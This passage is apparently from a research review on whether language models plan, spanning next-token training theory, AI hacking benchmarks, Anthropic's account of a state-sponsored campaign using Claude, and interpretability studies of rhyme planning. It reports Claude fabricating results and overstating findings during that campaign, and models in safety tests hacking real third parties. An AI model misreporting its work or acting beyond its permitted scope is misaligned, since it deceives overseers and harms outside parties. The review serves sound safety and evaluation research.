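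A model that can write before it answers can also avoid the star-graph failure by writing the route backwards, one easy lookup at a time, and then copying it out forwards. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), which studies whether models can discover multi-step plans without visible reasoning, avoids reinforcement learning because that training usually lets a model put its reasoning into intermediate tokens. Today's hacking agents do reason in writing, so the star-graph failure is better evidence of what the underlying model can work out before it writes anything than of what the whole agent can do.

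### How much of the blame belongs to next-token prediction?

Other researchers have reproduced the failure. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports that an ordinary next-token model trained on five-arm graphs again stayed at 20% accuracy on new puzzles, although its training loss converged. In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) used two-arm graphs and got 50%.

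Kitouni and colleagues see the puzzle as one case of a broader problem. The chain rule can split the probability of a text in any order. For two tokens:

$$p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1) = p(x_2)\,p(x_1 \mid x_2)$$

The two sides are equal for the true distribution, but a network trained only on the left side may estimate the right side poorly. A model trained on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" can learn to name the country when given Paris but still fail to name the capital when given France. Kitouni and colleagues call this the factorization curse. In a test with artificial pairs of keys and values, ordinary training gave 100% accuracy when the question followed the training order and 0% when it reversed that order.

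Their remedy is to hide a random share of the tokens, from almost none to all of them, and train the model to fill in the gaps. Next-token prediction becomes one of many training tasks. The model then scored 100% on both the star graph and the artificial pairs. Ordinary training on each sequence and its reverse scored 49% on the star graph, even though Bachmann and Nagarajan had succeeded by reversing the route. The results probably differ because Bachmann and Nagarajan's model also wrote the route backwards in the test, whereas this one still had to begin at the hub.

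The benefit was much smaller on real text. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, gap-filling raised accuracy from 4.3% to 7.9% in the difficult direction but lowered it from 14% to 11% in the easy direction. Kitouni and colleagues acknowledge that their objective is harder to optimise. Predicting the last word of a novel from a few pages is far harder than predicting the next word, and a model may train on many such problems without learning much.

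*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) disputes that the puzzle reveals a basic flaw in next-token prediction. Frydenlund confirmed that small transformers fail at the puzzle, even on graphs with only two arms and nine nodes. The experiments generated new puzzles throughout training, so memorising a fixed set cannot explain the failure. Frydenlund also found several small changes that made the puzzle learnable, most of which kept next-token prediction and teacher forcing.

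One change hid some of the correct earlier nodes during training or replaced them with random ones. Developers have long used this kind of noise for other purposes. In the example above, if the input hides 8, the model cannot predict 63 by copying and has to work back one step from 29. If the input hides 42, the model has to work back two steps to predict 8, and choosing 42 takes three. The noise turns one hard problem into a series of increasingly difficult ones, and learning each helps with the next.

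Frydenlund left the training method alone and changed the list of connections, keeping those within each arm in order while still mixing the arms together. Some of the models then learned the task, so part of the difficulty came from how the puzzle was presented. A standard language model can only pass information forwards through its input, which makes a chain of connections harder to follow when the list is jumbled.

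Frydenlund concludes that the original claim is "unfounded, or at least extremely limited". The evidence supports only the weaker conclusion, that the claim is extremely limited. Next-token training worked after a little noise was added to the input, so the objective can teach a model to look ahead. But the original failure is real, and none of these methods worked well as the graphs grew. Whether next-token training teaches a model to look ahead seems to depend on whether the data include easier versions of the problem, which a data set made up of a single hard puzzle does not.

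### Training a model to look ahead

In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) tried to build lookahead into training. Their example is a small Sudoku in which the first empty cell could be 1 or 3. A later cell can only be 3, so the first must be 1. An ordinary model has to fill in the first cell after a fixed amount of computation, whether or not that computation has taken the later cell into account.

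In their method, latent lookahead, the software takes the model's internal state, the list of numbers from which it would normally predict the next token, and feeds it back in as an additional input. It repeats this several times before the model writes a visible token. Training teaches the model to predict the next token from the first of these states, the token after that from the second, and so on. The states can also influence one another in both directions, so a conclusion about a later cell can change the prediction for the first.

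Noci and colleagues trained two-layer transformers from scratch on four kinds of puzzle. They compared latent lookahead with ordinary training and with "pause tokens", dummy inputs that give the model extra computation but don't train it to predict later tokens.

| Puzzle | Ordinary training | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
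| Logical connections in a graph | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

On the full-sized Sudoku, training the model to predict later cells nearly tripled the score, while additional computation alone made no difference. A larger model was not enough either, since a 32-layer model with ordinary training reached only 80% on the 4×4 puzzles. The maze result is much weaker because the improvement over ordinary training amounts to about six mazes in a test set of about 200.

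When Noci and colleagues added latent lookahead to models already trained on large amounts of text, most of the benefit disappeared. A model with half a billion parameters did no better on Sudoku and gained at most 0.7 percentage points on school mathematics problems. A model with a billion parameters gave mixed results on mathematics and logic. Noci and colleagues suggest that these models may already have learned to look ahead without the method. That would be important evidence about planning, but the experiment does not establish it. The method may instead be hard to teach to a model that is already trained, and the researchers observe that pause tokens also help less when developers add them late. They also trained each of these models only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

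### Why the ideal predictor looks ahead

The experiments so far concern what training produces in practice. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) examines what training would produce if it worked perfectly.

They begin with a different type of model, which gives a score R to each complete sequence. It turns the scores into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their total:

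$$p(y) = \frac{e^{R(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{R(y')}}$$

An energy-based model scores a whole text at once, but it is hard to use because turning the scores into probabilities requires a sum over every possible text. Blondel and colleagues prove that every such model has a matching next-token predictor that gives each text the same probability, and that every next-token predictor corresponds to a scoring of whole texts.

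The next-token predictor needs its own score, q, for each candidate token y after a text s. The two models match when:

$$q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s \oplus y), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{y} e^{q(s, y)}$$

r is the part of the whole-sequence score that the token contributes immediately, and s ⊕ y is the text with the token added. V is the value of a text, which summarises everything that could follow it. There is no V term for the final token because nothing can follow it.

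This is a form of the Bellman equation, which is used to analyse decisions made in stages. It defines an action's value as its immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leads to. The ordinary version values that situation by the best option available there. The "soft" version takes the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the options' values, which gives a result close to the best value while still counting the rest.

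A language with two tokens, A and B, and texts of exactly two tokens is enough to show how this works. Suppose that the whole-sequence scores are 0 for AA, 0 for AB, 3 for BA and −10 for BB, and that the first token contributes nothing by itself. The values after each possible first token are:

$$V(A) = \log(e^{0} + e^{0}) \approx 0.69, \qquad V(B) = \log(e^{3} + e^{-10}) \approx 3.00$$

The correct probability that the text starts with B is then:

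$$\frac{e^{3.00}}{e^{0.69} + e^{3.00}} \approx \frac{20.1}{22.1} \approx 0.91$$

If what follows had no effect, A and B would each have a probability of 0.5. B gets 0.91 because one of its continuations is very good. Its two continuations, 3 and −10, have a bad average of −3.5, but that hardly matters because the same model also chooses the second token, and after B it almost always chooses A. The disastrous BB appears in only about two texts in a million.

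The word "an" in the earlier fruit example works the same way. Blondel and colleagues show that this ordinary consequence of the chain rule has the same mathematical form as a decision that takes later rewards into account.

However, a high score in a model of text means only that the text is common, and V measures how much probability lies ahead, not how desirable the outcome is. A perfect predictor of chess commentary would predict a blunder as readily as a brilliant move. The scores relate to choosing actions for their results only if the texts record people acting for a purpose or a developer supplies scores that measure success. Blondel and colleagues show that training on a developer's scores fits the same equation. In the usual formulation of reward training, the ideal result is an energy-based model whose score combines the reward with the probability the starting model gave the text.

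### How the results fit together

Blondel and colleagues prove that teacher forcing has the same ideal solution as training on whole sequences. Applying their equation to the star graph shows that this is compatible with Bachmann and Nagarajan's result, although the two appear to conflict. If the correct route scores 0 and every other sequence scores minus infinity, the value after 42 is 0 and the value after each of the other four first steps is minus infinity. The ideal predictor therefore chooses 42 with a probability of 1, the same result as tracing the route backwards.

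The ideal predictor solves the puzzle and has a lower next-token loss, 0 rather than 1.61. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that training did not reach this solution. Blondel and colleagues likewise interpret the discrepancy as a sign that the objective is sound but its minimum can be hard to reach. A finite data set adds a second difficulty, because a model that has memorised all 200,000 training puzzles also has a loss of zero on them. Frydenlund's models failed even with a constant supply of new puzzles, which suggests that finding the solution during training was the greater obstacle.

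The proof also assumes that the predictor can store an independent score for every possible text. Computing those scores directly from an energy-based model would be impossible at any realistic size, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>470</sup> texts of 100 tokens. Training on examples avoids this calculation, but as Blondel and colleagues acknowledge, a real network still has to estimate the value of all those possible continuations from the text so far.

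Blondel and colleagues give a guarantee for imperfect predictors. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictor's distribution over texts and the ideal one, which is zero when the two match, is at most 2Tε, where T is the maximum length and ε is the largest error in any next-token score. If no score is off by more than 0.001, the limit is 0.2 for texts of 100 tokens, which is a close match. For 100,000 tokens it is 200, which rules out almost nothing. The real divergence could be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't show that it is small for a run as long as a simulated attack. Their experiments used tiny artificial languages, in which both types of model reached the same minimum.

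The ideal predictor is therefore not reliable evidence that language models plan, nor is the star graph reliable evidence that they don't, because small models could solve it with noise in the input, a different order or written intermediate steps.

### Large models and varied text

Neither result shows whether a large model trained on varied text looks ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary writing. They conjecture that it affects stories, but did not test this. In their example, a hero's friend suddenly turns against him and later turns out to have been a double agent. The writer must have had the explanation in mind when writing the betrayal. A model in training can predict the explanation from the betrayal already in its input, so it may never learn that the writer included the betrayal to set up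 the explanation.

Written accounts of intrusions might have the same effect, since the writer knows which early discovery turned out to matter. But a large collection of text also includes simpler cases, worked solutions and people explaining why they did something, all of which the star-graph data lacked. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that a model might learn their puzzle if its earlier training had included step-by-step path-finding. Measurements inside trained models provide more direct evidence than either result about which of these influences is stronger.

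Unlike the star-graph models, an agent can also try an arm and see where it leads. With five options and immediate feedback, it finds the right one after three tries on average, without any foresight. A sequence of 32 of these choices would take about 96 tries. If the agent learned only at the end whether all 32 choices had been right, it would have about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> combinations to search. How much foresight an attack requires therefore depends heavily on how soon a wrong choice becomes apparent. We can't learn that about a real network from the star graph or the Bellman equation.

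## 2023 to 2025: early hacking tests and the first reported campaign

In 2023 researchers began testing language models on capture-the-flag tasks, small hacking puzzles in which a wrong move usually shows up quickly. By 2025 they were testing models on simulated networks of dozens of machines. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a spying group had used its model against real organisations. The models had help from software, people or both at every stage, so a successful attack did not necessarily mean the model had planned it.

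### The first scores

One of the most popular early collections of hacking puzzles came from *InterCode* (2023), a framework for testing models that write code and react to the results. The collection has 100 puzzles from picoCTF, a high-school-level practice site. According to *InterCode*, an agent has to divide each goal into sub-problems, make multi-step plans to solve them and change strategy when a plan fails. If so, a high score would be evidence of planning.

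GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 puzzles. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81, and a system called EnIGMA solved 72 of 100. At the end of that year, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported that agents had solved 81 of the 85 puzzles they could attempt. The table shows how the paper's results with one model, GPT-4o, depended on the setup around it.

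| Arrangement | Tries per puzzle | Solved (of 85) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic scaffold | 1 | 26 |
| Basic scaffold | 10 | 43 |
| Better scaffold, no separate plan | 5 | 78 |
| Better scaffold, GPT-4o also writes a plan | 5 | 79 |
| Better scaffold, o1-preview writes the plan | 5 | 81 |

The better scaffold improved results far more than the separate plan did. Even without that plan, GPT-4o reasoned in writing before each action, so it may have done some planning there. But the agent often solved a puzzle in one or two turns, so these puzzles seem to have needed less planning than *InterCode* suggested.

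Extra tries also helped. Turtayev and colleagues link this to a Google DeepMind finding that agents often knew the right action but did not rank it first. Software that draws outputs at random will eventually pick such an action, given enough tries. Repeated tries work well on a puzzle that the tester can reset, but an intruder can't reset someone else's network.

Memorization may have contributed too. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit answers without solving the puzzles, it got nine right, although most of those puzzles were easy. In another run, an agent working on one puzzle used a web address from a different one. The researchers suspected that the training data included part of the collection but could not confirm it.

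In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) assembled 40 harder tasks from professional-level competitions and measured each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it. Without guidance, the eight models they tested solved only tasks that had taken those teams 11 minutes or less. The hardest task had taken almost 25 hours.

*Cybench* also has a guided mode, in which the model answers a series of questions that lead towards the flag, so a person has in effect already divided up the problem. In one example, GPT-4o failed to identify which file contained a weakness, but the next question included the file's name, and GPT-4o then retrieved the flag. A guided success is therefore much weaker evidence of the model's own planning than an unguided one.

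### Why a solved puzzle says little about a network

The designer of a capture-the-flag task chooses the target, makes sure it has a weakness and leaves out most irrelevant details, which settles many of the decisions an intruder would face. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a real intrusion, unlike the typical single-skill puzzle, may involve chaining several discoveries.

Covering more skills does not solve this problem. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) has 15 original challenges that together cover every category in a standard catalogue of attackers' behaviour. Leading models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus completed complex challenges without help, while smaller models failed most of them. But each challenge is separate, so a model could pass all 15 without having to decide which skill a situation called for.

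The scores also depended on the test setup. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* covers 14 models in 80 configurations, and small changes to the prompt or environment could alter the results considerably. OpenAI's o1 models scored poorly because safety filters blocked them, so their scores don't show whether they could plan.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 new challenges for Google DeepMind, covering the phases of an attack. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of them, including six of the eight easy ones and four of the 28 medium ones, but none of the 12 hard ones. They concluded that the model could not carry out an attack from end to end. This is a reasonable inference, because a model that fails at most of the parts is unlikely to manage the whole. Success at every part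 would be much weaker evidence that a model could carry out a whole attack, since it might still be unable to combine them.

An attacker on a network can also take much longer to find out whether a choice was useful. When researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built a test of network attacks, they observed that a clue on one machine may become useful only after several steps on another.

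### Forty simulated networks

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes that test, which has 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. The researchers modelled some of the networks on real incidents, such as the 2017 theft of personal data from the credit agency Equifax. An attack required between 5 and 104 tasks, depending on the network. Each system had five attempts per network, and it succeeded on a network if it obtained at least one valuable file or machine in any attempt.

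The researchers first tried existing hacking systems on ten of the networks, using leading models including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nearly all attempts failed. The setup that worked best was Sonnet 4 with a prompt the researchers had written with a security expert. They then ran this setup on all 40 networks, with and without Incalmo, a software layer that turns a model's high-level instructions into working commands.

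| Result on 40 networks | Sonnet 4 without the layer | Sonnet 4 with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success in five attempts | 3 | 37 |
| Success in all five attempts | 0 | 28 |
| At least half of the valuable assets obtained | 0 | 21 |
| All of the valuable assets obtained | 0 | 9 |

Successful attacks with the layer took 12 to 54 minutes and cost no more than $15 each. The networks had no active defenders, and the attacks relied on known weaknesses.

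Singer and colleagues also tested the layer with ten different models on ten of the networks, and every model succeeded on at least six. In the Equifax simulation, the small model Claude Haiku 3.5 took the data from every database with the layer, while the larger Sonnet 4 took only one file without it. They concluded that the layer mattered more than model size.

### Did the layer do the planning?

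The success of the small models suggests that it did, because they should have done much worse if good planning by the model had been essential. The arrangement did not require much foresight. In one run, Haiku 3.5 wasted 35 minutes by taking over all 15 outward-facing servers twice, and it still reached the data.

A further experiment supports this reading. Singer and colleagues replaced the layer's high-level steps with a set of smaller ready-made actions. The models no longer had to write the commands for these actions, yet none of the ten models succeeded on any of the ten networks. The high-level steps must therefore have provided both correct commands and knowledge of how to combine small actions, which is part of planning. The layer also gave the models some help with keeping track of the attack and choosing a route, and without that help they succeeded on one to five fewer networks.

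On the other reading, the layer removed low-level errors and left the choice of steps to the model. Anthropic favours this reading in its summary of an earlier version, comparing the layer to a translator. It also acknowledges that the researchers built some of the layer's tools with these scenarios in mind.

One recorded run fits this second reading. In the Equifax simulation, Sonnet 4 chose to take over a server that didn't get it any further. It then tried another, found login details there and used them to reach the databases. The layer carried out each step, but the model chose what to do after the first server didn't help.

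Caldera, an established attack program with more than 1,000 ready-made actions but no language model, also made little progress on the ten networks where the researchers tried it. The comparison is imperfect because Caldera did not have Incalmo's high-level steps. A better test would keep Incalmo's layer and replace the model with a simple fixed rule. If the rule did about as well, the model's choices could not have mattered much.

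Removing errors can also greatly increase an attack's chance of success. In the earlier example, an attack of 32 steps, each 90% reliable, succeeded about 3% of the time. If software combined the same steps into five, each still 90% reliable, the attack would succeed about 59% of the time with no improvement in the model's strategy. Singer and colleagues found that, without the layer, models used incorrect commands in 6% to 41% of the relevant tasks they attempted, depending on the model and network.

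But the models also chose their actions badly. Without the layer, between 47% and 90% of those actions were irrelevant to the goal, which is a failure of planning rather than execution. Another system, PentestGPT, found a server and then advised finding vulnerabilities as the next step, without suggesting how.

Both readings are partly right. The model chose the general course of the attack, and the layer supplied the method for completing each stage. The layer also made choosing easier by offering a few sensible options instead of every command a computer accepts. With so few options and quick feedback on each step, even a weak planner could succeed.

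*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (February 2026) reviews 28 hacking systems and draws a similar distinction. Some failures came from missing tools or poor prompts, and better engineering fixed them. Others came from poor planning or losing track of the situation, and persisted whatever tools the agent had. The review attributes this second group to agents' inability to judge a task's difficulty while working on it, and argues that larger models alone will not fix this. It appeared two months before AISI reported the first completed 32-step attacks.

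Models were already becoming less dependent on the layer. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 was markedly better at changing its approach when one failed. Schneier on Security's *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* (January 2026) quoted an Anthropic announcement that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on a minority of the networks without the custom toolkit. In the Equifax simulation, it extracted all the personal data.

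The advance was limited. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in two of five attempts at that simulation, and made no meaningful progress without the toolkit on five of the nine networks tested. Its success also depended on instantly recognising the publicly known flaw behind the real breach. Better recall therefore explains part of the improvement, but not all of it, because the older Sonnet 3.5 had failed partly by misjudging its situation and giving up too early. AISI later compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on ranges without such a layer.

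### The campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a few intrusions. It banned the accounts over the following ten days and notified the affected organisations.

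Anthropic estimates that its model, Claude, did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and had to approve the move from surveying a target to attacking it, the use of stolen login details, and the final selection of data. According to Anthropic's shorter summary, people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next stage.

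These figures measure labour, which is a poor guide to planning. Some of the most important choices, such as whether to attack and what to steal, can take a person only ten minutes and so count as very little of the work.

The full report is also inconsistent about whether Claude or the group's own software did much of the planning. One passage describes Claude as dividing an attack into tasks and assigning them to other copies of Claude. The next paragraph calls it "an execution engine within a larger automated system", in which separate "orchestration logic" kept track of the attack and moved it from one phase to the next.

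The group also concealed its purpose by telling Claude that the work was defensive security testing and giving it tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. A copy of Claude with information about only its own task could not have chosen its actions in order to steal secrets. It could still plan within that task, over a shorter range than the whole campaign. Anthropic reports, for example, that Claude determined on its own which login details gave access to which services.

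Claude often reported successes it had not had. It reported obtaining login details that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, because the group had to check every result Claude reported.

Some of these errors would have become obvious anyway, since a false password fails as soon as someone tries it. But nothing on a network would show that a document had been wrongly described as secret or valuable, so an unsupervised agent could keep acting on that kind of mistake for the rest of an attack.

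In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described more human involvement. Klein said people did the hardest part, which was building the framework around Claude. An operator then entered a target and clicked a button. Claude listed what it found, and a person reviewed the list before Claude tested for weaknesses. Klein called the campaign the most autonomous misuse that Anthropic had seen, but "not fully automatic or fully agentic". He estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

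Anthropic's own tests support this more modest account. According to CyberScoop, the tests showed "a critical gap" in Sonnet 4.5's ability to carry out mostly autonomous operations from start to finish. A framework and a human reviewer could fill such a gap, as Incalmo did on the simulated networks.

### Doubts about the evidence

Some security researchers objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check the story. Anthropic had not published any "indicators of compromise", the technical traces that reports of this type normally include so that other organisations can look for the same intruders. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the report contained nothing defenders could act on, and that existing products could already detect the techniques it described. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others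 with whom it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to publish them.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked for information that private indicators would not provide. According to CyberScoop, she wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated compared with standard tools, how often people had intervened and how reliable the outputs were. Those answers would make it much clearer than a single percentage does whether people or the AI planned the attacks.

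The day after publication, Anthropic also corrected its summary, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. That is still too fast for a human typist, so the correction doesn't undermine the claim that software was doing the work. But a fixed script can also send requests at that rate, so the rate alone doesn't show that a model was making decisions.

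Yann LeCun went further and attacked Anthropic's motives. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, he accused the company of scaring people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence, and told a US senator that he was being played by people seeking "regulatory capture". Anthropic has a commercial interest in how governments regulate its competitors, which is a reason to want independent evidence but doesn't show that any particular claim is false.

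The Stack notes that the security firm Volexity, which did publish indicators, had concluded in October 2025 that another group with suspected links to China was using language models. Volexity based this partly on the group's nonsensical decisions. Its finding makes Anthropic's basic claim more plausible, but hardly suggests that the models were planning well.

Experts who accepted the general outline still disagreed about how autonomous the campaign was. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen called it a "hybrid model" closer to advanced automation than to true autonomy. Mitrokotsa found the 90% figure hard to believe because linking complex phases without human checks remains difficult. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought many details seemed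 plausible but that Anthropic had probably overstated the autonomy.

Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, drew nearly the opposite lesson. He considered the individual attacks trivial but thought the AI's direction of them was new. His conclusion depends on whether Claude or the software around it connected the steps, which Anthropic's report leaves unclear.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, questioned why Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could build their own, and suggested that they wanted attention. If so, the campaign may not be typical of how capable groups use AI.

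The published evidence suggests that Claude carried out long stretches of work in real intrusions and made some choices within them, while people set the goals and approved the main transitions. Anthropic had little reason to make up its reports that Claude fabricated results and needed human review, since both make its product look less capable. Its estimate that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work is much harder to evaluate, because the company has not explained how it divided the work into units.

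### From capability to risk

Before Anthropic disclosed the campaign, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argued in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that even an accurate measure of a model's hacking ability would not be enough to estimate how much harm to expect. They point out that a risk assessment normally identifies a hazard, estimates how often it will occur and considers the consequences. A test score covers the hazard and part of the frequency, but not whether attackers will want to use the capability or how much damage they could do with it.

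Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information. The FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022 and models write fluent emails cheaply. An industry group saw a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a free domain name service. They infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited attackers, but concede that adoption might simply be slow.

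Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested three models on 100 technical questions an attacker might ask. The models answered at least 90% of them, but accuracy ranged from 33% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They judged the risk to be moderate because the answers sped up known techniques without enabling new ones and were useful mainly to people who already had some expertise.

They acknowledge the objection that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous, so broad testing could give early warning even of capabilities that no attacker yet uses. They reply that researchers have limited time and still need some way to set priorities. This is reasonable, but it does not make capability tests less useful as warnings. Turtayev and colleagues' results also show that a low score can greatly understate what a model can do with a better scaffold.

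The campaign fits Lukošiūtė and Swanda's framework quite well. They had predicted that attackers would adopt AI where it let them pursue many targets at once, and the group pursued about 30. They had also observed that hacking agents often required custom software and great skill to build, and that more attackers might adopt them if they became easier to build. Klein's account suggests that in September 2025 they still largely required that work and skill. As long as people have to build software that supplies much of the plan, autonomous attacks will mostly be available to groups that already have skilled staff. A model that could plan for itself would make them available to many more people.

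## 2024 to 2026: the search for plans inside the network

Anthropic's report on the September 2025 campaign describes what Claude did, but a record of actions cannot show whether a model chose an early action because of what it expected later. An agent may search a server for passwords because it plans to use them to reach a database, or because that step usually comes next in accounts of intrusions, and the command would be the same in both cases. AISI had a similar problem with its own tests in 2026. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that, after models had tried to hack real third parties, AISI's researchers were not yet sure when the agent "understood it was taking real world action".

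Philosophers disagree about whether planning requires an internal representation of the future. But if a model has one, researchers can look for it in the network and test whether it affects the model's output.

### Reading the network and changing it

At each layer, a model computes a list of numbers for every token it processes. Qwen3-32B, an open model, has 64 layers and 5,120 numbers in each list. A probe is a simple formula, often a weighted sum, that researchers fit to these numbers to predict something, such as a word the model will write eight tokens later. If the probe also works on new texts, the model's internal state contains information about that word.

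A model may not be using the information that lets a probe predict its later tokens. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later tokens, but counting in twos takes no planning.

In an intervention, researchers change a model's internal state and observe how its output changes. They can suppress part of the state, add something to it (steering), or replace it with the state from a different text (patching). If suppressing the representation of a later word also changes the words leading up to it, the model was using that representation. A large enough change can make any model produce nonsense, so careful researchers also test random changes for comparison.

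### Preparing for later tokens

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, asked why a model's internal state contains information about later tokens. One possible explanation is pre-caching, in which the model computes something to help with a later token even though it is no use for the current one. The other is breadcrumbs, in which the model computes only what helps with the current token, and the results happen to help with later ones too.

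Next-token training can produce pre-caching, because a model predicting a later token draws on the states it computed at earlier ones. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position j, and $\theta_i$ the model's parameters as it uses them at position i. The training signal is then:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The terms with j = i improve the prediction of the next token. The terms with j > i adjust the computation at position i to reduce the loss on later tokens. Ordinary training therefore rewards preparation for later tokens, even though each part of the loss concerns only one token. Wu and colleagues removed the terms with j > i to produce "myopic" models. The myopia gap is the myopic model's loss minus the ordinary model's.

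The first test used a task designed to require preparation. The model reads a series of random numbers, and at each position the right answer is either the current number or the sum of a sine function applied to each of the previous ten. Computing each sine as its number arrives is much easier than computing ten at once. When the sum was the right answer 30% of the time, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.26. Probes confirmed that the ordinary model computed each sine on arrival, before it was needed.

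The gap was much smaller on ordinary text. A small GPT-2-style model reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could see only the current token reached 5.33. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text. Wu and colleagues concluded that small language models mostly leave breadcrumbs. When they repeated the comparison on a family of models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more as the models grew and was no longer negligible in the largest.

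All of this training text came in passages of 64 tokens, so the experiments could not have detected preparation over longer distances. Pre-caching also falls short of planning. In the number task, the model stores sines for later, but its outputs don't affect what comes next, so it never chooses an output to bring about a later one.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

The best-known evidence of such a choice comes from rhyming couplets. The second line has to make sense and end with the right sound. A model could choose the rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the line, or choose it first and write the line to fit.

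Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024, produces its output. They trained a more readable substitute for part of the network, with 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept such as a particular word. They traced which features activate which others to infer possible explanations for the model's output, then tested those explanations by intervening in Claude itself.

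Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for the rhyming sound became active at the end of the first line and, at the line break, activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", before Claude wrote the second line. The "rabbit" features activated features connected with comparisons, which helped produce the word "like" halfway through the line. The "rabbit" features also promoted "rabbit" as the final word.

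Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made Claude write a different line, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The researchers could also insert a word that was not already a candidate. After a first line about moonlight, inserting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". This line leads sensibly to "green" but doesn't rhyme with "light". When they inserted "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, Claude ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. In the carrot couplet, the intervention worked only at the line break.

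This is planning on a very small scale, because the expected ending affects the choice of earlier words. It is unclear how common such planning is. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because their method missed some or because Claude does not always plan. They also say that the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are the successes.

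### Planning and improvising in the same model

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* turned the idea behind the rhyming study into explicit criteria. A model counts as planning only if it has a feature that represents a later token that does not appear in the prompt. Suppressing that feature early must also change the next token, change at least one token on the way to the later one, and remove the later token from the output. If the feature has an effect only when the model is about to write the token it represents, the model is improvising.

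The researchers applied these criteria to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. Given the same line about the carrot, it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met the criteria. Features for the sound of the rhyme and features for compulsion (from "had to grab") combined only at the last word. Gemma and Claude both produced an acceptable rhyme, so a reader could not tell from the two lines that only Claude had prepared its rhyme in advance.

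The researchers then took 60 short programming tasks that Gemma could solve. They labelled 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and gave the other 36 neither label. Some cases were ambiguous because the later token was already in the prompt, or because suppressing the feature produced gibberish. In one of the planned tasks, Gemma had to arrange digits into the largest possible number. It started its program with the word "digits" because it was about to sort them. When the researchers suppressed the features for "sort", the program started with "max" instead, never sorted anything and failed its tests.

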